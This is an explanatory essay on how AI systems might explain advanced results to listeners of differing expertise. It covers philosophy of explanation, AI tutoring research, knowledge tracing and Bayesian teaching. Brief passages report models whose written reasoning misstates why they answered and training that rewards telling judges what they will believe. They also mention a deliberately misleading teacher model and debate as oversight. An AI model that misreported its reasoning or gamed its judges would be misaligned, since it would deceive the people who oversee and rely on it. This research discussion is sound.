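# Explaining advanced AI results to people: simplification, visualisation and explanation fitted to the listener

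## What does it mean to make an AI's result comprehensible to someone?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce proofs, diagnoses, game moves and plans that few people, and sometimes no one, can follow. Making such a result comprehensible means explaining it so that the listener, the person or group receiving the explanation, understands it. Here, a listener understands a result if they can use it, say why it holds and apply its idea to new cases. A tailored explanation has content, order and form that suit a particular listener or kind of listener. Whether a capable enough system could produce one for any result and any listener is an open question, and the answer depends partly on what counts as an explanation.

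### One result, three listeners

In an invented example, an AI system searches the records of a network of epilepsy clinics and finds that a common pair of drugs fails more often in carriers of a certain gene variant. Drug A prevents seizures and drug B treats depression. Among carriers who take both, 40% have seizures again within a year, against 8% of other patients on the same pair. Drug A works only after one of two liver enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) converts it into its active form. The variant disables the first enzyme, and drug B blocks the second. Most people on both drugs still have the first enzyme, and carriers on drug A alone still have the second, so this problem arises only in carriers who take both drugs.

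A pharmacologist gets the names of both enzymes, the blood levels of the active form in carriers and non-carriers, and the dose at which drug B starts to block the second enzyme. From this she can predict that any other drug that blocks that enzyme will cause the same failure, and design an experiment to check. Her version leaves out which patients to test and what to prescribe instead.

The family doctor hears that carriers cannot activate drug A while drug B is in the body, that a gene test finds the carriers, and that another antidepressant avoids the problem. This is enough to treat the next patient correctly, but not to foresee trouble with a new drug, because the doctor never heard about the second enzyme.

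The patient hears that the body has to switch the seizure medicine on, that the patient's body does this weakly, and that the antidepressant makes it weaker still. So patients in this position should not take the two together, should not stop the seizure medicine on their own, and should tell any brothers and sisters, who may carry the same gene. A person can act on all of this, but the explanation leaves out every number, and so omits the fact that more than half of the carriers on both drugs had no seizures that year.

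### The result and the computation behind it

Explaining an AI's result means saying why it holds, which differs from explaining the computation, or what the model did to arrive at its output. Nobody in this story asked how the system found the pattern, which would have required an explanation of the computation in terms of patient records and statistical weights. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of research on how people explain things to one another, makes a similar distinction, noting that a justification shows why a decision is good without necessarily describing the process behind it. The field of explainable AI, which tries to make the decisions of AI systems intelligible to people, has mostly worked on the computation. *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations* (Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues, 2021)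 reports that the vast majority of the field's applications describe how a system reached one decision from one piece of data. That kind of account matters most when the result itself is in doubt. If most of the carriers in the records happened to attend one badly run clinic, people would have to look at the data to discover the fault, because the enzyme explanation would hide it.

The earliest explanation programs explained a result by showing the steps that produced it. MYCIN, an expert system built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections by applying some 450 if-then rules that its builders had collected from physicians. Scott, Clancey and colleagues reasoned in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that where the rules adequately show why the program acted, an explanation can consist of printing them in English. In their sample session, the program asks whether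 a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the user types WHY. The program lists what it has already established about the organism (its reaction to a stain, its rod shape, its tolerance of oxygen). It then gives the rule it is applying, which is that if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" for a particular family of bacteria. If the user types WHY again, the program gives the goal that the rule serves.

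William Clancey then tried to teach medical students with the same rules, through a tutoring program called GUIDON. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) found it "completely surprising" how little the printed rules could do for a student. For example, one rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight but omits the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. Physicians who followed such rules very often could not give the reason either. MYCIN also tried its rules in numerical order, so it often asked one question before another only because of the numbering. That explanation describes the computation accurately but gives no medical reason. Clancey was describing how the tutor was built and ran no controlled trial, so the paper identifies what the traces lacked but does not measure how much this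 hindered students' learning.

### Correct is not the same as understood

People can verify that a result is correct without understanding it. MYCIN did well in several formal evaluations, so a doctor could have good reason to trust its advice without knowing why the advice was right.

Mathematics now has the purest form of this. A formal proof is written in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. One such language is Lean, which dates from 2013. Its small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows by the rules of logic. Acceptance shows only that the formal statement follows from its assumptions.

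Lean's acceptance of a proof doesn't show that the formal statement is the one people had in mind. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) warns that Lean will certify "a flawless proof of a subtly different theorem". If someone means to prove a claim about all even numbers but mistakenly restricts it to those below a thousand, the certificate looks the same. Acceptance also doesn't explain why the theorem is true; the same essay calls establishing a result and understanding it "distinct achievements".

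Mathematicians have faced that second gap since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours suffice for any map. Their proof relied on a computer to check more configurations than anyone could check by hand. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) recounts how people accepted the theorem but kept looking for a proof that explains why four colours are enough. The essay connects this with the mathematician William Thurston's view that his profession produces human understanding rather than a list of certified theorems. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers, passed certification within a day in November 2026, before anyone had written out the argument for human readers.

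*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) gives a plausible explanation of why confirming a proof and understanding it seemed like the same thing for so long. People could confirm a proof only by reading it, and they came to understand it as they read. A mechanical checker can confirm a proof without anyone having to read it.

Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, describe what a reader gains from understanding as a "causal narrative" of how the conclusion follows, one that shows which parts of the argument it mainly depends on, which are new and which are routine. A reader with that narrative can judge whether the method will work on a related problem, and can expect to repair a small error without losing the whole proof. The pharmacologist's prediction about other drugs is the same sort of gain.

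### Faithful and merely plausible

An explanation can satisfy a listener and still be wrong. Clancey notes that medical students long learned to think of "bacteria eating glucose" because the picture helps them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research has discredited the picture, but it still works as a memory aid.

A plausible explanation sounds right but may not be faithful, meaning that it may not give the real reasons for a result. Miller points out that if the aim is to make people trust a system or act in some useful way, a less likely but more convincing explanation may work better than the true cause. Dazeley and colleagues add that explainers need not even believe in the causes they offer.

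A short explanation can still be faithful. A better test than length is whether the factors it keeps would still produce the result. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a system that weighs a hundred facts about a loan applicant but names only the top one or two as its reasons. With only those, the decision might have gone the other way, so the short explanation misleads. The patient's story about the weak switch has a similar flaw. It describes one switch where the body has two, so someone who took it literally would expect drug B to weaken drug A a little in everybody. The story is sound advice for this patient but a poor basis for predictions about other people, and the patient has no way of knowing that.

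### Why an explanation needs an audience

The three tellings would differ even if all were perfectly faithful, and a long tradition in philosophy holds that they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* counts Bas van Fraassen's theory among the pragmatic ones, in which explanation depends on the people involved as well as on the facts. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), van Fraassen treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question and argues that such questions have unstated parts. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why he chose the apple over the other fruit in the garden, or why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers only the second question. The full question is "Why P, in contrast to the other members of X?", where P is the fact and X, the contrast class, is the set of alternatives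 the questioner has in mind.

The drug result shows that the right explanation depends on X, because two questions about it have different answers and neither answer fits the other question. The gene variant explains why seizures returned in carriers and not in other patients on the same two drugs. The reason they returned after a carrier started drug B, and not before, is that drug B blocks the second enzyme.

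Which kinds of factor count as relevant also depends on context. Van Fraassen borrows an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, in which four people explain the same road death. The physician cites haemorrhage, the barrister cites the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder cites a defective brake, and the town planner cites the tall shrubbery at the turning. These explanations do not combine into a single larger one, because the planner holds the brakes fixed and imagines the shrubbery gone, while the carriage-builder holds the shrubbery fixed and imagines a working brake.

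According to van Fraassen, information becomes an explanation only once there is a question, with its contrast and its interest. An omniscient being would have all the information that any request for explanation could call for, but this would not be a complete explanation from which each listener receives a part. If that is right, a system that handed over all its information about the two drugs would not yet have explained anything. In his theory, only scientifically relevant factors can explain, and context determines which of them do, so the patient's star sign explains nothing. Critics think the theory needs tighter limits, since otherwise almost anything could count as explaining almost anything.

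The psychological evidence runs in the same direction. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications and found that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, which Miller calls the foil, and that they want one or two causes picked out of a long chain. An adult can tell a child why a bouncing ball stops without starting from the Big Bang. Statistics satisfy people less than causes do, so "40% of carriers" explains little until the enzymes come in. And explanation is a conversation, in which explainers fit what they say to what they believe the other person already believes. (How a system could form such beliefs about a listener is a hard problem of its own.)

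An explainer has less to explain when it knows the foil, the alternative the person has in mind. In Miller's example, a program that sorts pictures of small creatures is asked why it labelled one a beetle rather than a spider. It need only mention the six legs, not the eyes or wings. The foil also points to the part that the person has not understood. But people usually leave the foil unspoken, and a system that guesses the wrong one will give an answer that is true but useless. Printing the whole causal chain does not solve this problem. In Miller's view, a user might build an explanation from such a chain, but the program has not given one. This is a fair description of what went wrong with MYCIN.

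It is less clear how far these findings apply to proofs. Miller limits the survey to everyday explanations of particular events, and reports a dissenting view that some why-questions have no foil because people ask them out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world. A mathematician who wants to know why a theorem holds may well be asking that kind of question. The findings fit diagnoses, accidents and refused loans much better. Dazeley and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has hit someone, where the owner and the authorities may need different accounts. They cite an engineering standards group that has suggested five audiences for such systems, from users to accident investigators.

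### Lowering the content or raising the listener

A listener's background is the concepts, facts and skills they already have. When a result is beyond that background, an explainer can simplify the content, as in the patient's version, which left out the enzymes, or teach the prerequisites, the concepts a person must grasp before the result makes sense.

Either way, the explanation has to end somewhere. As Clancey explains, it satisfies listeners when it connects to something they already accept. An explanation of the tetracycline rule could go down to the theory of chemical bonding, but for most students it can stop at discoloured teeth, because they don't need to be told why people dislike black teeth. Sometimes the connection is to a more general idea. To explain why a low white-cell count suggests certain bacteria, Clancey first relates the count to weakened defences, and then to infection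 by organisms that normally live in the body. A student who already pictures infection as a war can understand the rest without further explanation.

MYCIN could do neither of these things for a particular person. Clancey observed in *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* that it had no model of its user, so its explanations never varied with the user's competence or interests. GUIDON added justifications for the rules, patterns that grouped them, and a running record of what each student seemed to know. But it still assumed that students already had the vocabulary and knew the general form of a diagnosis.

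Simplifying a result takes minutes but leaves the listener's background knowledge unchanged. Teaching the listener the background can take anything from an hour to several years, but it also helps them understand the next result. A family doctor with an hour to spare could learn about the two enzymes and would then foresee the danger with the next drug that blocks the second one. The patient might reasonably prefer to use the hour for something else.

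## Who proposes that AI explain its own results to people, and how would it work?

A family doctor with an hour to spare would need a teacher who understands the two enzymes and can work out what the doctor already knows. Several researchers have proposed using an AI system as that teacher, either the system that produced the result or another working alongside it. The proposals range from a one-page note to a working chess program, but few include any test on people.

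### A conversation in which each side models the other

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues make the fullest case for AI explaining its own results to people, in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025). LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots. In "agentic interpretability", a model takes the initiative in helping a person understand, over many turns of conversation. It builds a listener model, an estimate of what the person knows, believes and wants. The person, in turn, forms a better picture of how the model works and what it knows.

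With the epilepsy drugs, the doctor might ask why the patient has to change antidepressants. The system would first find out whether the doctor knows that the liver must activate some medicines, and skip explaining this if so. After introducing the enzymes, it might ask the doctor what would happen to a carrier on a different antidepressant that also blocks the second enzyme. A wrong answer would show what to explain next. Kim and colleagues argue that a system without a model of the listener has to guess what the person needs or say far too much. They compare such a system to a chatbot whose user must keep repeating that they don't know string theory.

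One of the main uses they foresee is teaching people ideas that no human has yet had. They borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the range of tasks that a learner can manage with guidance but not alone. In their hypothetical example, an AI chess tutor notices that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It introduces an idea unknown to human players, which it calls super_chess_37, and sets puzzles that build up to it. To test the player, the tutor would show new positions and check whether the player agrees with it about where the idea applies. The example builds on *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), which took ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

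Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation covers only what comes up in it, so it may miss important behaviour. They think conversation may be the wrong tool if a model doesn't cooperate or successfully deceives people, and that inspecting the model's internals may suit safety-critical uses better. They add that models often can't explain why they behave as they do, much as native speakers can't state the rules of their own grammar.

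This last problem matters more for some results than for others. A written proof contains its own justification, so a model can explain it even if it can't report how it found it. But there may be no shorter way to state the reasons for a chess move than the network's full evaluation of the position, and a model that can't report on that evaluation has little to base an explanation on.

### Tutoring people in what AI does better

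Eric Chu reached a similar idea after an experiment on whether methods for explaining models help people work with AI. Chu's short note *Preparing for superintelligent AI tutors* concludes that "they aren't very useful". It lists other purposes explanations might serve besides improving joint performance on a task: debugging a model, certifying a model, and "AI pedagogy", which means using the model as a tutor on tasks where it outperforms people. Unlike joint work, where a person needs help only with the case at hand, tutoring should leave the pupil with a skill they can use without the model.

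The proposal assumes that whatever makes the model better can be put into concepts people can grasp, and Chu leaves open how to do that. At the time, it was hard to find tasks on which AI outperformed people, beyond obvious candidates such as chess. Such tasks are no longer scarce. Zhu, Lu and Ding note in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) that OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, and that AI systems can finish such work faster than people can understand it.

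Zhu and colleagues propose running human learning and machine work side by side, each with its own schedule and budget, so that slow learning does not hold up fast work. In one of their examples, an AI system repairs a fault in an online service, and the repair goes live once it passes its checks. An engineer then reconstructs the fault and tries out possible repairs on a separate copy. Learning has to come first only where a person must make a decision that depends on it. Zhu and colleagues apply their approach to two hypothetical cases, an energy technology and a public investment decision, and do not measure whether anyone learns more.

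### Chains of explainers

If an AI is too advanced for people to understand its results, a weaker and more human-like system might translate for it. An early, related proposal is Stuart Armstrong's "Chaining God", which Alex_Altair summarises in the LessWrong post *AGI Chaining*. People may be unable to follow a vastly superhuman AI but still able to talk with a mildly superhuman one. When that AI builds a more capable successor, it stays at its own level so that it can keep communicating with its makers. Each successor does the same when it builds the next AI.

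Armstrong wanted to keep control of such systems, and the chain mainly serves to establish trust, since each AI checks that the next is trustworthy. According to *AGI Chaining*, this slows progress because each new AI must remain simple enough for its creator to understand. An explanation is harder to pass down the chain than a verdict, because each system has to restate the content for a weaker one and may leave something out, as the patient's version of the drug story left out the second enzyme.

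Plans for shorter chains, with a single translator, had appeared by 2017. Future of Life Institute's *Explainable AI* (2017) describes the computer scientist Dan Weld's idea of a second system that would study a diagnostic program, learn where it was likely to fail, and answer a doctor's questions about it. In Boston University's *AI Research Seeks to Grow Trust between Humans and Computers*, the researcher Kate Saenko proposes a second network that can examine the first network's inner workings and put its choices into words. Saenko's team expected that making the first network explain itself would slow it down.

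The most developed attempt so far is in chess, where the strongest programs choose moves without giving reasons. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) connects such a program to a small language model that had almost no chess training. The researchers first taught the language model to read the chess program's internal signals by asking it questions with checkable answers, such as which pieces stand on a given file or what the board will look like after several moves. They then had it write explanations based on examples by a larger model. Its explanations were fluent but recommended weak and even illegal moves.

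To improve them, the researchers had the model analyse the positions that would follow its most promising moves. The model combined those analyses into one account of why the best move was best and the others were worse, and the researchers trained it on that account. Over seven rounds, the model's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median of 2730 for grandmasters on the chess site Lichess. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a far larger general model, reached 2071.

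This counts against the hope that a translator can stay weak. The language model's explanations became worth reading only as its chess improved, and even then the pair apparently played below the "near-superhuman" level of the network alone. Language models rated the explanations for coherence, so it is also unclear how much a player would learn from them.

General-purpose models also struggle to explain another system's results. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) asked eight of them why a chess engine preferred one move to another, and their answers often relied on surface features of the position. When simply asked, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1% on a measure of whether the stated idea generalises. It scored 29.6% with a method that first searches for reusable chess ideas and then explains the move in terms of them. The method involved no further training, so the model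 could explain moves considerably better than it did when simply asked, though still not well.

A simple kind of translator is already in everyday use. Anthropic tells developers that the reasoning its Claude models display is a summary, never the raw text. According to the company's report on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, quoted in the forum thread *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, "an additional, smaller model" summarised the longest reasoning, about 5% of cases at the time. These summaries shorten a model's reasoning but do not fit it to a particular reader.

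Another approach is to change the strong model so that weaker ones can follow it directly. In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) had a stronger and a weaker model write solutions together, tossing a coin to decide which would write the next stretch. They reinforced only solutions that reached the right answer, so the stronger model did better when the weaker one could continue its work. On school arithmetic problems, the stronger model habitually used a special notation that the weaker one had not learned. Its use of the notation fell from 99% to 0% within 20 training updates, and its accuracy stayed above the weaker model's. However, dropping a notation is easy and these problems take only a few steps, so it is not yet clear whether this training would make a hard idea easier to follow.

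In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) want developers to routinely assess legibility, which is how easily a reader can follow and check a piece of reasoning as written. The readers in their paper are weaker models.

### What a human judge has to follow

Other proposals need explanations so that people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. BlueDot Impact's *What is weak-to-strong generalisation?* illustrates the problem with a program so complicated that even a computer science expert cannot audit it. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an equally capable opponent is looking for the flaw.

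Debate requires less of an explanation than teaching does, because people can verify a result without understanding it. Suppose two systems disagree about whether the epilepsy patient should change antidepressants, and the answer depends on whether drug B blocks the second enzyme. A judge can check one laboratory measurement and reach the right verdict without learning why only carriers are at risk. The same is true of schemes that split a question into small pieces for different people to check, since each person may be right about one piece without seeing how the pieces fit together.

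In another respect, debate is more demanding than tutoring, because the explanation has to withstand an opponent's criticism. A tutor working alone with a pupil has no opponent to correct it. In a debate, if one system gave the patient's version, with its single weak switch, the other would gain by pointing out the second enzyme.

### The argument in four premises

The teaching proposals rest on a common argument, though none of them sets it out in full:

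1. The system understands the result.
2. The system can model the listener.
3. A path exists from the listener's background to the result.
4. The system is disposed to take that path.

If all four hold, the system can and will get the listener to understand the result. Each can fail separately, and each has to be judged on different evidence.

The first premise requires more than producing the result. The chess network finds superb moves but produces no explanation of them. Other models give reasons, but these may be wrong. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites experiments in which models' written reasoning often made false claims about why they had given an answer, though a model that misreports its own computation might still explain the result correctly. A more basic problem is that a system may have no reason to give. The system that searched the epilepsy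 records found only a pattern, and explaining it required someone who knew about the enzymes. If nobody had studied them, the next step would have been laboratory work. Zhu and colleagues argue more generally that explanation and practice can improve a person's understanding, but only investigation can supply missing evidence.

Testing whether a system can model the listener partly means measuring whether its estimates, such as GUIDON's record of each student, match what people can do, and whether explanations based on those estimates teach people more than a single explanation given to everyone. Kim and colleagues expect this to be difficult even with a narrow audience, since experts who went to the same school and work on the same project may still prefer different kinds of explanation.

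Opinions differ most on the third premise. The forum post *The super is in the equipment not the intelligence* says that any expert can explain anything to a motivated learner, given enough time, and that an output nobody could ever follow would not be intelligent. The physicist David Deutsch likewise thinks that people can understand anything that can be understood. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) are more cautious in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, saying that people can often, but not always, understand AI-generated results.

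The forum post's argument proves less than it seems to. Its claim about unintelligible outputs allows for "sufficient time and background", but the listener lacks the background. A proof that a computer has checked is also not noise just because nobody can follow it. The useful evidence comes from attempts to teach people what a superhuman system has learned, which can at least show that such teaching is possible in particular cases. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because a better teacher might have succeeded.

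The fourth premise concerns how the system will use its ability. Situational Awareness' *IIIc. Superalignment* predicts that people will have no hope of understanding what superintelligent systems are doing "except as they might choose to explain to us". This can go wrong even if the system is not hostile. Suppose its trainers reward explanations that people judge to be correct. The system can earn the reward by giving its real reasons or by predicting what the judges would believe. Where the judges can check the answer, both habits earn the same reward, so training does not favour the honest one. The difference appears only when the judges cannot check the results, which are the ones people most need explained. Prover-verifier games, which are experiments that reward a model for solutions a weaker checker can verify, bear on whether training can do better.

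### Solving and explaining as separate skills

The first doubt about the argument is that a system can be very good at finding results and poor at explaining them. Many people are like this, and tests of language models as tutors have found the same. *Is your multimodal large language model a good science tutor?* (2025) found that models needed some ability to solve science problems to tutor well, but that this ability alone was not enough. One small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, scored high on solving and low on tutoring.

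*MathTutorBench* (2025) found that models specialised for teaching mathematics lost some of their ability to solve problems, and that models that solved problems accurately often taught badly. *TeachBench* (2026) had models teach simulated students material from China's university entrance examination. The models did better when students could apply a piece of knowledge directly than when students had to combine it with a complex situation. Explaining a new research result is probably more like the second case.

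One reason may be that developers mostly train models to answer questions. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) found that the general models which most improved students' success rate also often gave away the solution. A student who has just seen the answer will get it right without learning much.

The natural reply is that developers can train models to explain, just as they train them to solve problems. The same paper tries to make models better tutors through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Its comparisons also show that the reward is hard to choose. LearnLM 2.0, a specialised tutoring model, had the best scores for teaching style and rarely gave answers away, but its students improved little, perhaps because it did not give direct help when they needed it.

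There is other evidence that AI can explain well. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) compared how expert human tutors, novice tutors and language models replied to the same student mistakes. The experts scored above average and the novices well below it, while some models came close to the experts. The scores don't measure what students learned from the replies. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research up to August 2026, answers with "a conditional yes". Studies with human students show that tutoring by language models can improve learning, but fluent conversation and high ratings for teaching quality do not show that students have learned.

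The reply is probably right about familiar material. School subjects come with textbooks, known misconceptions and exam questions, so a model can learn from explanations that already work, and its trainers can check whether a student has improved. A new proof comes with none of these, so a system teaching it would have to work out which prerequisites matter, invent the examples, and find a way to tell whether the listener had understood.

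## How can a system work out what a particular listener needs to be told?

Good tutors estimate what the listener knows, choose something to say, watch the response, and revise the estimate before going on. Researchers have turned each step into a computer procedure, mostly to teach programming and school subjects. Language models can now attempt all these steps in ordinary conversation, but they are still poor at estimating what the listener knows unless they ask questions.

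### Estimating what the listener knows

One of the most widely used methods is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed in the early 1990s for a program that taught people to code. It treats each skill as something a learner either has or lacks, and keeps a running probability that the learner has it. The calculation uses a starting probability and three rates. The slip rate is how often people who have the skill answer wrongly, the guess rate is how often people who lack it answer correctly, and the learning rate is the chance of picking up the skill at each attempt.

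Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, give the formulas for updating the estimate. After a correct answer, the new probability is:

P(known | correct) = P(known) × (1 − slip) ÷ (P(known) × (1 − slip) + (1 − P(known)) × guess)

Suppose a system is explaining the epilepsy result to the family doctor, and asks a question to test whether the doctor knows that one drug can weaken another by blocking an enzyme. The system starts with a probability of 0.4 that the doctor knows this, a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2, and the doctor answers correctly. The chance that the doctor knew the idea and answered correctly is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the chance that the doctor did not know it and guessed correctly is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The new estimate is therefore 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. After a wrong answer, the same reasoning gives 0.04 ÷ 0.52, or about 0.08.

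The doctor may also have learned something from the question, so the method adds a learning step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775. Two more correct answers would take it past 0.95, the level at which Corbett and Anderson's tutor counted a rule as mastered and moved on. Some versions of the method also subtract a little for forgetting.

Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, tested the method on 25 students learning to program in Lisp. The tutor tracked 35 rules for writing programs. Each student did 40 exercises, then between 1 and 49 more, depending on how many the tutor calculated they needed. The tutor's predictions of how often students would get each step right matched their actual performance fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71.

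The final quiz results were less encouraging, because students who had needed more exercises tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.44). By the tutor's estimates, every student had mastered every rule, so the slower students should have caught up. One possible reason they didn't is that the tutor used the same learning rates for everyone, and so overestimated how much the students who made more mistakes had learned.

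Another explanation is that some students had learned different rules from the ones the tutor was tracking. The early exercises used simple lists, so students could do them using everyday knowledge of lists, without understanding that a Lisp list can contain other lists. Similarly, the doctor might answer the question about enzymes correctly just by remembering that some medicines carry a grapefruit warning.

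The method also depends on good values for the slip, guess and learning rates. Corbett and Anderson estimated theirs from earlier students' answers, but a system explaining a new result has no earlier students. Pradhan and colleagues point out that even with plenty of data, several sets of values may fit the same answers equally well, so their software reports a range of plausible values for each rate. Neural networks often predict students' answers more accurately, but they show little about what a student has learned. On several datasets, their advantage also shrinks once the older method allows for forgetting.

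### Using prerequisites to ask fewer questions

Testing every concept separately would take too long, but concepts depend on one another, so one answer can provide evidence about several. A prerequisite graph shows these dependencies as arrows, each running from one concept to another that requires it.

A simple graph for the epilepsy result might have five concepts. The listener first needs to know that the body has to activate some medicines, and then that enzymes do this. They can then learn, in either order, that a gene variant can disable an enzyme and that a drug can block one. The fifth concept is the result itself, which requires the other four. Five concepts have 32 possible combinations, but only seven include the prerequisites of every concept in them. If the listener never slips or guesses, three well-chosen questions are enough to tell which of the seven they know.

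Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne developed this idea into a mathematical theory, which they summarise in *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (2015). They call the exact set of concepts that a person has mastered a knowledge state. Only some sets can occur as states, and the collection of these is a learning space if it meets two conditions:

- If one state contains another, a learner can get from the smaller to the larger by mastering one concept at a time.
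- Knowing more never prevents learning. If a person could learn some concept next, then so could anyone who knows everything that person knows and more.

In one of Doignon and Falmagne's examples, ten kinds of algebra problem have 1,024 possible combinations, but only 34 of them are possible knowledge states. A full beginning algebra course may have 650 kinds of problem and many millions of states, yet they report that 25 to 35 questions can assess a student efficiently. Millions of students have used ALEKS, a commercial tutoring system based on their theory. Once the system has estimated a student's state, it can work out what the student is ready to learn, which is any concept that would turn that state into another possible one.

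The theory can also represent different routes to the same concept, which a simple graph cannot. A doctor might come to understand enzyme blocking through biochemistry, or by seeing how grapefruit affects patients on certain medicines. A graph with arrows from both would wrongly make both necessary. The better route for a tailored explanation depends on what the listener already knows.

Doignon and Falmagne, however, call drawing up a learning space "enormously demanding and time consuming", and they rely on huge collections of students' answers to do it. Nobody has such data for a newly proved theorem. A formal proof records which earlier theorems it uses, but this list doesn't match what a reader must learn, because many of the theorems are routine and the idea that makes the proof easy to follow may not be among them.

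### Choosing what to say

Once a system has an estimate of what the listener believes, it can choose the example that will change those beliefs most usefully. Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths set out a theory of how to do this in *A Rational Account of Pedagogical Reasoning* (2014). In their approach, often called Bayesian teaching, the probability that a teacher picks example x is proportional to how strongly the learner would believe the target idea h after seeing it:

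P(teacher picks x) ∝ P(learner believes h after seeing x)

Suppose a teacher wants a listener to realise that a set of numbers is the "powers of two", {2, 4, 8}, but the listener thinks it might be the "even numbers to ten", {2, 4, 6, 8, 10}. The listener assumes that examples are drawn at random, with replacement, from the true set. The chance of drawing a 4 is then one in three if the set is the powers of two and one in five if it is the even numbers. If the listener starts out thinking the two sets are equally likely, seeing a 4 raises their belief in the powers of two from 0.5 to (0.5 × 1/3) ÷ (0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1/5) = 0.625.

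A listener whose belief starts at 0.2 reaches only 0.29 after one example, 0.41 after two and 0.54 after three. So a teacher who wrongly assumes a starting belief of 0.5 might stop after one example, while the listener still strongly favours the even numbers.

In this case 2, 4 and 8 work equally well as examples, because each fits both ideas. But suppose the listener is also considering "whole numbers up to four", {1, 2, 3, 4}, and finds all three ideas equally likely. Then a 2 or a 4 raises the listener's belief in the target only to 0.43, while an 8 rules out the extra idea and raises that belief to 0.625. By the formula, the teacher should pick 8 about 42% of the time, and 2 and 4 about 29% of the time each. The best example therefore depends on which mistake the listener is likely to make.

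Listeners can learn more from an example if they know that someone chose it to help them. If the two original ideas are the only possibilities, a teacher who had the even numbers in mind would usually show a 6 or a 10, because either would rule out the other idea, and would show a 4 only 12% of the time. A listener who reasons this way and sees a 4 raises the probability of the other idea from 0.5 to 0.74, compared with 0.625 without this reasoning. People seem to choose examples like this. In one of the experiments by Shafto and colleagues, participants had to teach someone the position of a hidden rectangle by marking points, and they tended to mark opposite corners.

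The same reasoning makes listeners easier to mislead, because they draw conclusions from what the explainer leaves out. The epilepsy patient heard about one weak switch and could reasonably infer that there wasn't a second, since somebody would have mentioned it.

For Bayesian teaching to work, the system needs a list of the ideas a listener might hold and how likely each one is. For a new result, the system would have to predict the likely misconceptions itself. The list must also include the target idea, because a listener who lacks the concept gives it a probability of zero, and under the formula no example can raise that probability.

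Saying too much can also do harm. In the expertise reversal effect, help that benefits novices makes learning worse for people who already know the subject. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues found this in a 2001 study of trade apprentices learning to write programs for relay circuits. At first, apprentices who studied worked examples did better than those who solved problems by themselves. With more training this advantage disappeared, and eventually solving problems worked better.

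*A Cornerstone of Adaptivity* (2025), by Leonard Tetzlaff and colleagues, pooled the results of 60 studies of the effect. With more help, people with little background scored about half a standard deviation higher, while people with a lot of background scored about 0.4 standard deviations lower. The usual explanation is that experts have to match the extra material to what they already know, which takes attention. If so, a proof that spells out every elementary step for a beginner may be harder for a specialist to learn from, because the new idea is hard to find among the familiar ones.

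When a system is unsure what a listener needs to be told, it can leave part of the choice to the listener. *I don't know anything about laptops!* (2026), a study of online shopping assistants, suggests giving everyone a one-sentence explanation of each technical category and letting people open a longer one. This spares experts the extra detail, but it depends on novices noticing what they don't understand.

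### How well language models judge a listener

An early test of the whole process used language models as both teacher and student. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (2023), Swarnadeep Saha, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal had a stronger model explain a limited number of questions to a weaker one. From a few examples of the student's work, the teacher predicted the student's chance of answering each question correctly with and without an explanation. It then explained the questions with the largest predicted gain. Choosing questions this way helped the student more than simpler methods did, and the student also improved on later questions without explanations. A deliberately misleading teacher could lower the student's accuracy to chance.

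People are harder to predict, because the same person can't answer a question both with and without help. *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) studied 25,033 conversations between people and Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. GPT-4 Turbo rated each user's expertise on a five-level scale from the user's messages. Separately, it read only Copilot's replies and rated the level of user they seemed to be written for. That level was above the user's rated expertise in 57.4% of conversations and below it in 4.2%.

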